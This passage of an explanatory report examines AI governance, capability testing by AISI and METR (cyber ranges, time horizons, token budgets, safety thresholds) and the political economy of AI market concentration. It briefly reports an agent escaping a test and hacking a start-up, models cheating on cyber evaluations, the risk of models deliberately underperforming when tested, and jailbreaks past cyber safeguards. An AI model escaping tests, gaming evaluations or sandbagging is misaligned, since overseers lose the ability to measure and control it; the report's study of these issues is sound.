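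Companies may have more influence through expertise than through money. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government as officials developed the approach behind the June executive order. It is now drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, partly because governments have no agreed standard for when to act. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to use and to find. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic, which lost two models over that finding, is therefore helping to write a standard under which it would probably have kept both. The standard may still be sensible, and few people outside the companies know enough to write a better one, but somebody with no product at stake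 should check it.

Executives also advise governments directly. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk of SpaceX and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril. Three watchdog groups are suing for access to its meetings and records. A judge has called its work "entirely opaque", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). MITRE, the non-profit that runs the project, says participants gain no advantage in winning contracts.

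Governments can also come to depend on a supplier. In November 2026 Poland agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for Maven, battlefield software from the American company Palantir. Poland's defence minister said the country would keep the servers, the data and "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* objects that this doesn't settle who updates the software or what happens if Poland wants to stop using it. The minister replied that no European supplier could match Maven.

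The Pentagon is in a stronger position because it can choose among AI developers. If only one company could do the work, a government would find that company's restrictions much harder to reject. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Even so, the Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude and kept negotiating after the designation, telling Anthropic "we are very close here".

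### When the two kinds of power combine

State power is a clear check on a company when officials act against its interests, apply the same rules to its rivals, and answer to a court. The June order met the first condition but not the second, and it ended before judges had much chance to review it. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that Washington has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for using it. Congress has begun to consider one. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and hacked a start-up, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

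The settlement that ended the June dispute looks more like a combination of company and government control. Government testers will see powerful models earlier, which could help them catch dangers. But the arrangement depends on promises from a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company also could not risk open hostility with the administration, as Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The arrangement also gives officials early access to capabilities that the public lacks, which is relevant to the risk that a small group might use AI to seize power.

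The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato expects such alliances because large technology companies and populist politicians both dislike regulators and courts that slow them down (*Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy*, Social Europe, 2026). Anthropic's year fits this only partly, because the administration attacked the company twice, and the company went to court and asked for binding rules. Project Meridian fits better, because the watchdogs want to enforce a law meant to open such panels to the public.

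People outside the United States had no part in this, although the June order was aimed at them. Their governments can regulate a platform that operates in their own markets, as the European Commission did with Meta and WhatsApp. But if the Commission had told Anthropic to restore Europeans' access to Fable 5, the company would have had to break American law to comply.

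## What does a technical capability assessment measure?

The June dispute over Fable 5 was partly about what someone could do with the model once they got past its safeguards. Evaluators answer such technical questions with a capability assessment. They choose a harm or a task, build tests for it, and give the model the tools and budget it needs to perform as well as it can. Someone, usually the developer, then compares the result with a threshold and decides which safeguards the model needs.

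Two organisations outside the AI companies do much of this testing: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the British government, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Frontier developers also run their own tests, and their safety frameworks contain the thresholds.

### Building a test for one harm

AISI tests whether an AI system could break into a company's network without human help. Some of its exercises each test a single skill, but a real attack requires linking dozens of steps over hours or days, so AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must take over from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and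 completing 22 steps on average.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

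The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was watching the network or responding, it had no real users, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. But the result may also understate what the models could do in a real attack. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI regards the result as a minimum, and better tools or a human guide might have improved it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also thinks that many real company networks have weaker defences than the range. The result is strong evidence that the models can attack a hardened network unaided, but much weaker evidence about whether they could escape the notice of a competent security team.

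### Measuring the length of tasks

METR uses a more general measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. The current version, from January 2026, has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful professionals' times as the task's length. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the length at which that chance reaches 50% is the model's "50% time horizon".

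The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with h at two hours and b at 1 would succeed on two-thirds of one-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 30 minutes, so the 50% horizon is a poor guide to whether anyone could rely on the model.

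A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

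The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The human times are those of capable people who are new to the project. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole work instead of relying on automatic checks.

The best models are starting to exceed what the test can measure reliably. In May 2026 METR added an early measurement of Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had to estimate the rest. Longer tasks would help, but they would require paying experts to spend days on each one.

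### Getting the model's best performance

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators gave it poor tools. AISI notes that better prompting or access to software can raise a model's performance after training, and that bugs in a test can lower it. METR therefore tries different tools on a small set of practice tasks before running the real ones.

Scores can also be too high, for example when a model exploits a flaw in the test to earn points without completing the task. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR searches for suspicious runs by computer and by hand, and its reviewers correct the scores.

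The opposite problem is that a model may deliberately do badly, perhaps because it has recognised the test, so a low score can be falsely reassuring. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it concluded that this was unlikely, partly by using AI to review the model's written reasoning. This check works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

### Why compute at run time changes the score

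Even a well-run test gives different scores when the model is allowed different numbers of tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes what happened when the institute raised the cap.

A model can use extra tokens to make one attempt longer, which gives it room to explore, check its work and fix mistakes. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. When AISI raised the token budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, its estimate of the best models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks rose about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14.

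Newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones do. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Testing with a small budget therefore understates both what today's models can do and how fast models are improving.

Making several attempts also raises the chance of success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 30% of attempts, so by this formula five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. The formula overestimates this chance when a model fails for the same reason every time, as GPT-5 apparently did on a third of its two-hour tasks.

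Somebody must also be able to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when a program either runs or crashes but much harder with medical advice. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

Large teams of agents can combine both methods by trying many approaches at once and building on whatever works. A single score cannot represent all these possibilities, so AISI recommends reporting a curve of performance against budget. METR (2026) likewise notes that a measure of ability has to account for spending where more of it brings much better results.

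### A $168 result and an 880,000-hour result

The budget a capability needs affects who can use it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If every agent worked throughout, they used about 880,000 agent-hours.

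GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. At the same hourly rate, the Navier–Stokes work would have cost up to $9.6 million. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ, some of the 10,000 agents may have been idle, and OpenAI presumably pays less for its own models than its customers do. But the Navier–Stokes work used up to 57,000 times as many agent-hours, so the difference in cost would still be large even if the hourly rate were far off.

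For the larger effort, control over compute largely determines who has the capability. Few organisations could afford such an effort, and fewer still could get enough chips to run 10,000 agents at once. Anyone without their own chips would need a very large contract with someone who has them.

Millions of people could pay $168, but most of them can't access the version of the model that AISI tested, which had no cyber safeguards. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI says that the public version has tighter limits and that people must pass a separate check to use its cybersecurity functions. OpenAI's decisions about access therefore matter more here than ownership of chips. The price is also falling. The same task cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra, the previous version.

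Some results lie in between. AISI cites a test by Epoch AI in which a model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding a program, work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost roughly $2.30 per million tokens, and at that rate a billion tokens would cost about $2,300. A small business could afford that once, but probably not every day.

### Comparing the result with a threshold

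Safety frameworks state in advance what level of ability would require stronger protection. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the highest level for cybersecurity is "Critical". A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal.

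Tests of GPT-6 Astra give different impressions of these two routes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluator's challenges on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top tier, Elite. That gives little reason to think it has met the first definition. Zero Energy fits the second better, because the models received only a goal and had to find their own way in. AISI says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. But a simulation with nobody defending it isn't quite the "hardened target" the framework describes, so the rating involves some judgement.

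Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was Critical, and it increased its testing of safeguards and security without waiting for proof. When there is uncertainty, a rule like this leads to more protection than one that requires proof that a model is Critical.

OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a persistent user can still get through. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and sets stricter limits for those it considers higher risk.

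Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development, because progress could outrun the safeguards. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called an overall speed-up of more than twofold plausible. METR, which read that version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

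No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so Anthropic's choice of words mattered more than the number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

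A developer that sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results has a lot of discretion, even when it acts in good faith. Some laws reduce this discretion by using training compute as a threshold, though compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

### What a score leaves out

AISI's 12 successes out of 12 apply to GPT-6.2 Astra with particular tools and a particular budget. A new owner would not change the score, as in the invented example of Cedar. Evaluators want this because a test that also rated the owner would be harder to repeat and would go out of date whenever a contract changed.

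The result also leaves out how many copies the holder can run. A million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 runs at the median price, while a hospital checking its own defences might need only one run. The score doesn't show who could stop those runs, for instance by suspending a customer's account.

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Who benefits also depends on who gets access first. Defenders with several months' head start can use the model to find and repair weaknesses, but if attackers get it at the same time, they may move faster than the repairs. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying that an attacker would still have to get past the model's safeguards and "avoid or outpace" any security team on watch. How hard this is depends on the developer and the victim as well as the model.

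### What evaluators can see

Anyone with an account can test a public model, but only the developer can provide a version without safeguards, a model it hasn't released, or records of its research. METR's recent work at Anthropic required access to unreleased models and research records. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal test scores, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents.

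METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the current speed-up to AI's help with research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

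The main published evidence is an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a figure of 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models.

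Staff were more enthusiastic, and in informal polls and interviews those using Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Even if this were accurate, research might go only twice as fast, because some steps, such as waiting for experiments, don't speed up. People also judge their own productivity badly. In May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for, among other things, drawing conclusions from a staff survey that provided little evidence.

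Outsiders who tested only public models would have missed part of the increase in capability. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one of them scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can replace the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a few cases, Anthropic had never shown METR the information. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning that relied on it.

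Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible and would justify the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the secrecy serves safety and how much protects Anthropic's lead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report. Legislators could then examine the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

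METR's published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that it did not give a favourable verdict in return for access. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. METR does accept free tokens from developers, and it couldn't have done this work without Anthropic's invitation. A company that expected a bad result could decline to invite any evaluators. Evaluators sometimes also have to trust what a developer tells them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in its test results for GPT-5.

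Longer tests could deepen this dependence. If METR gave a model six attempts at each of 100 tasks, with a billion tokens per attempt, the tokens would cost about $1.4 million at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Governments can afford this more easily than a non-profit can, but they also need developers to cooperate. Anthropic promised American officials compute for testing only as part of the settlement over Fable 5, and AISI's published Zero Energy results so far cover only OpenAI's models.

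## What does a political economy analysis examine?

METR could study Anthropic's unreleased models only because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic then decided how much of the evidence METR could publish. Political economists study relationships like this, in which one organisation needs something that another can refuse to provide, and the terms of access affect what everyone else learns.

A political economist follows an AI system's supply chain and asks who owns each input, who depends on the owner, where the profits collect and who sets the rules. They also examine how economic power turns into political power and back. Akimitsu's account of this process comes from the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political power, because a very profitable company can afford to lobby and has profits to protect. If it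 wins a favourable rule, its profits grow and it can lobby more. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, sees this kind of regulatory capture in AI safety rules. The cycle can be interrupted because companies lobby against each other and governments sometimes act against rich ones, as the Pentagon did against Anthropic.

Profits from AI may go to a part of the industry that most users never see. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that cloud companies are best placed to profit from AI, because developers need ever more of their compute. Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 are consistent with this: compute and infrastructure cost it 58% of its revenue, and it made an operating loss. But cloud companies must pay for chips and buildings out of what they receive, so the payments alone don't show how much profit they made.

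Marciniak, writing about human rights in the European Union, divides the analysis into four stages. He identifies the assets that give companies power, traces how control over them affects particular groups, and works out which legal rights are at stake. He then judges each remedy by whether it reduces dependence, improves transparency, or lets people take part in decisions or challenge them.

### A university lab that needs credits

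Suppose a university lab wants to know whether a frontier model gives safe medical advice in long conversations. The model is closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet. The lab needs 10 billion tokens, which would cost about $23,000 at the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. A company could easily pay that, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 85% of academic AI researchers had no budget for cloud computing. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs, the chips most AI runs on. The lab therefore applies to the developer for free credits, which OpenAI and Anthropic both offer to researchers.

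The developer owns the model, and a cloud company probably owns the chips that run it. The lab owns its four GPUs, its questions and its results. It depends on the developer for access to this model, while the developer doesn't need the lab. The lab could switch to an open-weight model, and the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, would let it examine the inner workings of one for free. But it would then be studying a different model from the one patients are using. Without credits, the lab might fall back on a free or older version, as researchers at poorer universities often do, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

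Credits don't solve every problem. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates or compares models or tries to explain how they work, partly because developers disclose too little. For example, a developer might change a model halfway through a study without telling the lab.

The credits cost the developer less than their face value, because it pays only the running cost of serving the lab. In return it gets free testing, and students who learn on its product may later pay for it. The developer also sets the terms, which can determine which research the lab may do, how long the developer keeps the lab's data and when it may suspend the account. Even researchers who win credits can face what *After the Award* (2026) calls an "authorization gap".

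The case becomes political when a health ministry uses the study to write rules for medical chatbots. If labs avoid questions for fear of losing their credits, the ministry will see too little evidence of harm. Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, warns that technology companies are in a strong position to shape what people know, and don't know, about AI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that dependence can compromise researchers' independence even if nobody censors them.

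The government could respond by paying for the lab's compute. A pilot of the National AI Research Resource, an American public programme, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. But Vipra and Myers West warned in 2023 that the original proposal would have amounted to one or a few contracts with the large cloud companies. The lab would then depend on the government, which would itself depend on the same cloud companies.

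This analysis shows how a company could influence research, but not whether it has done so. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of how funding shapes the use of AI in science, discloses that its researchers received OpenAI credits of the kind they were studying. That doesn't make the findings wrong. Researchers could measure the influence by comparing labs that narrowly won credits with labs that narrowly missed them, to see whether the winners chose different topics or reported fewer problems.

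### Why high fixed costs favour a few firms

Economists usually start with the cost of making and running a model. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, distinguish three kinds of cost. Training a foundation model, which developers can adapt to many uses, has a large fixed cost that doesn't depend on how many people use the model. Adapting the model to a particular use adds a smaller fixed cost. Running the model costs little per answer, but the total grows with use.

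If training costs F, running costs c per unit and the developer sells q units, its average cost per unit is F/q + c. A revised version of *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives figures that can be used for F and c. The compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. OpenAI charged about $10 per million tokens for GPT-4o in 2024, which was probably close to its running cost. Together, these figures roughly describe the costs of a hypothetical developer.

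| Tokens sold | Training cost per million tokens | Running cost per million tokens | Average cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | $130.00 | $10 | $140.00 |
| 10 trillion | $13.00 | $10 | $23.00 |
| 100 trillion | $1.30 | $10 | $11.30 |

A newcomer selling 1 trillion tokens would have six times the average cost of a rival selling 10 trillion, even with an equally good model. If total demand is 10 trillion tokens, one firm can supply them for $230 million, while five equal firms would spend $750 million because each has to train its own model. Economists call this a natural monopoly. Vipra and Korinek accept that a single producer would be most efficient in theory, but it would also have great power over its customers. They want regulators to keep the market open to new firms and to treat the leading producers somewhat like public utilities, with rules on quality, fair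 prices and equal access.

Intense competition can come before concentration. Once the five firms have trained their models, the $130 million is spent whether or not they sell anything, so any price above $10 per million tokens is better than losing a sale. If they keep undercutting each other, the price falls towards $10 and none of them recovers the cost of training. Some then leave or merge, and the survivors can raise prices. Korinek and Vipra note that many digital platforms of the early 2000s went through a similar shake-out.

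The number of firms a market can support depends on how fast it grows relative to training costs. If customers together pay M more than the running costs each year, and every firm must spend F a year on training, at most M/F firms can break even. With M at $2.6 billion and F at $130 million, there is room for 20. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled each year. If F tripled each year while M stayed the same, there would be room for six firms after one year and two after two years. If M also tripled each year, there would still be room for 20. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether the market or training costs will grow faster.

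Other advantages favour large firms. One model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, so a developer can enter a new line of business without training another from scratch. Researchers like to work where there is plenty of compute, and the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022. A developer with a better internal model may build the next one faster and extend its lead.

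On the other hand, a person gains little directly when others join ChatGPT, so one of the forces that concentrated social networks is weak here. Data from users can improve a model, but Korinek and Vipra don't consider it the main source of quality, and each extra batch may help less than the last.

### How the economists' prediction has fared

In 2023 Vipra and Korinek described a market led by one model, OpenAI's GPT-4. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking, and Korinek and Vipra described the competition as fierce. OpenAI's best model was likely to win only 58% of head-to-head comparisons with the best model from Anthropic, the fourth-ranked developer. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, so a newcomer willing to spend enough could still enter the market.

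The original prediction was partly right. Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition among models behind the frontier, and a laboratory that overtakes a 20-month-old model may still be behind the frontier. The close competition at the frontier fits less well with a natural monopoly, although weaker firms could still drop out later.

Later data also show more competition. The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of developers offering the best quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically kept such a position for only a few months. A model can qualify by being cheap, however, so the eight developers' models were not necessarily all among the most capable. The OECD still expects the risks to competition to grow,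 because a few firms control chips, cloud computing and data.

Fixed costs remain important even with so many people using AI. Anthropic's 2026 share filing showed that most of its compute goes to research and development, which it must pay for before it knows how well the next model will sell.

### Studying dependence and influence

Critical scholars ask how companies' control over compute, data and money affects research and public policy. Their work overlaps with the economists', and some scholars, such as Jai Vipra, have worked in both traditions. Vipra and Myers West use the computer scientist Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available chips. Companies that have spent heavily on those chips benefit when researchers keep choosing ideas that need them.

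Some of this work is statistical. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After a team using GPUs won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, AI researchers unexpectedly turned to deep learning, which needs much more compute. Other areas of computer science changed far less, so the study used their conferences to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without this shift, and compared the estimate with the actual number.

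| Group | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 5 fewer |

This is good evidence that the rise of deep learning changed who publishes at leading AI conferences. The evidence that compute was the reason is weaker, because it comes mainly from analysing the words in the papers. Large companies also had better data and were hiring professors away from universities, which could also explain the change. The method may also overstate the change. If companies moved researchers into AI from other areas, their output in those areas would fall as their AI output rose, and the gap between the two would exaggerate the growth in AI output.

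Funding is another measure of influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, about 12% of company-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another, but the effect was only about 2%.

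These figures are a minimum because authors don't always acknowledge their funding. The extra citations don't prove undue influence, since companies may simply fund strong researchers. More worryingly, an earlier study that Gnewuch and colleagues cite found that 59% of papers about AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies.

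Companies dominate the building of AI models far more than the writing of papers. In 2024 they produced nearly 90% of notable models, and Epoch AI found none from universities.

Businesses can depend on large technology companies too. *Big AI* (van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari, 2024) used the public product pages of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds to sort 852 products by type. Only 86 were classed as AI and machine learning, but many of the others also mentioned AI. Overall, 49% of Google's products, 37% of Microsoft's and 9% of Amazon's mentioned it. The researchers conclude that AI has become part of cloud computing. A business that adopts a cloud company's AI tools may therefore also come to rely on its databases and storage.

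Product pages are good evidence of how the services fit together, because customers' engineers need accurate instructions. They are much poorer evidence of how many businesses depend on a service or how hard it is to leave. Counting mentions of AI may also partly measure marketing, since a company can add the term to a page without changing the product.

### How it differs from a capability assessment

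Capability evaluators and political economists may study the same developer and collect almost entirely different facts.

| | Capability assessment | Political economy analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What can this system do with given tools and a given budget? | Who decides how people build and use AI, and who gains? |
| Unit studied | a model or system | a company, market, contract or government |
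| Evidence | test results and timings of human experts | ownership records, contracts, prices, lobbying reports and interviews |
| Time scale | days to months, repeated for new models | years to decades |
| Typical remedy | stronger safeguards, limited access or a delayed release | competition enforcement, access rules or public compute |
| Typical blind spot | who controls the system and how many copies they can run | what the system can do and how fast that is changing |

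The university lab from the earlier example might assess the medical chatbot's capabilities, while a political economist studies the lab's dependence on the chatbot's developer.

### Objections and replies

Predictions of concentration can be hard to prove wrong, because if many firms are still competing, defenders can say that the shake-out hasn't happened yet. Korinek and Vipra's comparison with early digital platforms leaves room for this defence. But their argument also implies that the number of frontier developers should fall if training costs grow faster than the money available to pay for them. An economist could test this by predicting in advance how many developers will remain by a given date. Ahmed and Wahed's study shows that claims about dependence can also be tested statistically, though it doesn't settle the cause.

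Some critical scholars seem to treat AI's abilities as hype. Whittaker puts the word "advances" in quotation marks and says that those of the 2010s were "not due to fundamental scientific breakthroughs in AI techniques". Van der Vlist and colleagues write of an "alleged transformation". Whittaker's claim looks too strong even for the 2010s, since Google researchers published the Transformer, the new design behind today's language models, in 2017. The scepticism is also harder to justify now that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem and taken over a hardened network unaided.

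Whittaker's defenders can reply that her claim is mainly about where the progress came from. If it came from buying more chips, ownership of the chips becomes more important, which is a good reason to study it. But this is still progress, so an analyst should also examine what the chips have made possible.

Treating capability as constant is a subtler mistake. AI systems can become far more powerful without any change in who depends on whom, as happened in the invented example, where Cedar's ownership table stayed the same. Korinek and Vipra avoid this mistake by considering several futures. If AI adds only 0.07% a year to economic growth, as the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024, they expect market concentration in AI to have little importance in economic history. If AI can do any cognitive work, the market for it could be the entire economy, and whoever controls it could gain unprecedented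 power. Their conclusions about concentration therefore depend on a forecast of capability that can't be made with economics alone.

Critics also accuse political economists of condemning large firms too early. A merger between a supplier and the company it supplies can sometimes help everyone involved. Suppose a service costs $20 per customer to provide and attracts 100 − P customers at a price of P dollars. If one monopoly supplies the computing and another sells the service, the supplier earns the most by charging the seller $60 per customer, and the seller then earns the most by charging $80, which attracts 20 customers. A merged company would charge $60, attract 40 customers and make a profit of $1,600, compared with a combined $1,200 for the two separate companies. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge this benefit but warn that a merged company may also cut rivals off from an essential input.

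Marciniak's test for private governance answers part of this objection, because a company doesn't fail it just by being large. Authorities must still decide when to act. The OECD warns that acting early may hamper innovation, while acting late may leave a few firms too entrenched to dislodge. Competition authorities remember acting slowly on digital platforms, but Korinek and Vipra caution them against assuming that AI will repeat that case. Temporary measures, such as the European Commission's order on WhatsApp, reduce the harm from acting too early or too late.

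## Do cheaper and open-weight models undo the concentration?

The economists' argument that AI tends toward concentration starts with the high fixed cost of training a model. Better algorithms reduce that cost every year, and a company that downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to pay it at all. If strong models become cheap to train and free to copy, owning most of the world's chips might give a company much less control over who uses AI.

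### How fast training gets cheaper

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), into a single capability scale. They assumed that C = k ln F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms.

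Models in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so comparing them shows the effect of compute alone. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

Suppose training a model takes $100 million of compute today. If the cost of matching that model falls by a factor of six each year, it will be 100/6^t million dollars after t years, halving about every 4.6 months. The table compares this rate with two other estimates.

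| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
| Sixfold | $17 million | $2.8 million | $460,000 |
| Ninefold | $11 million | $1.2 million | $140,000 |

The threefold figure is an older estimate, cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Ho and colleagues got ninefold when they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones. Better chips also provide about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year. Together with a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms, that would reduce the cost after three years to about $210,000.

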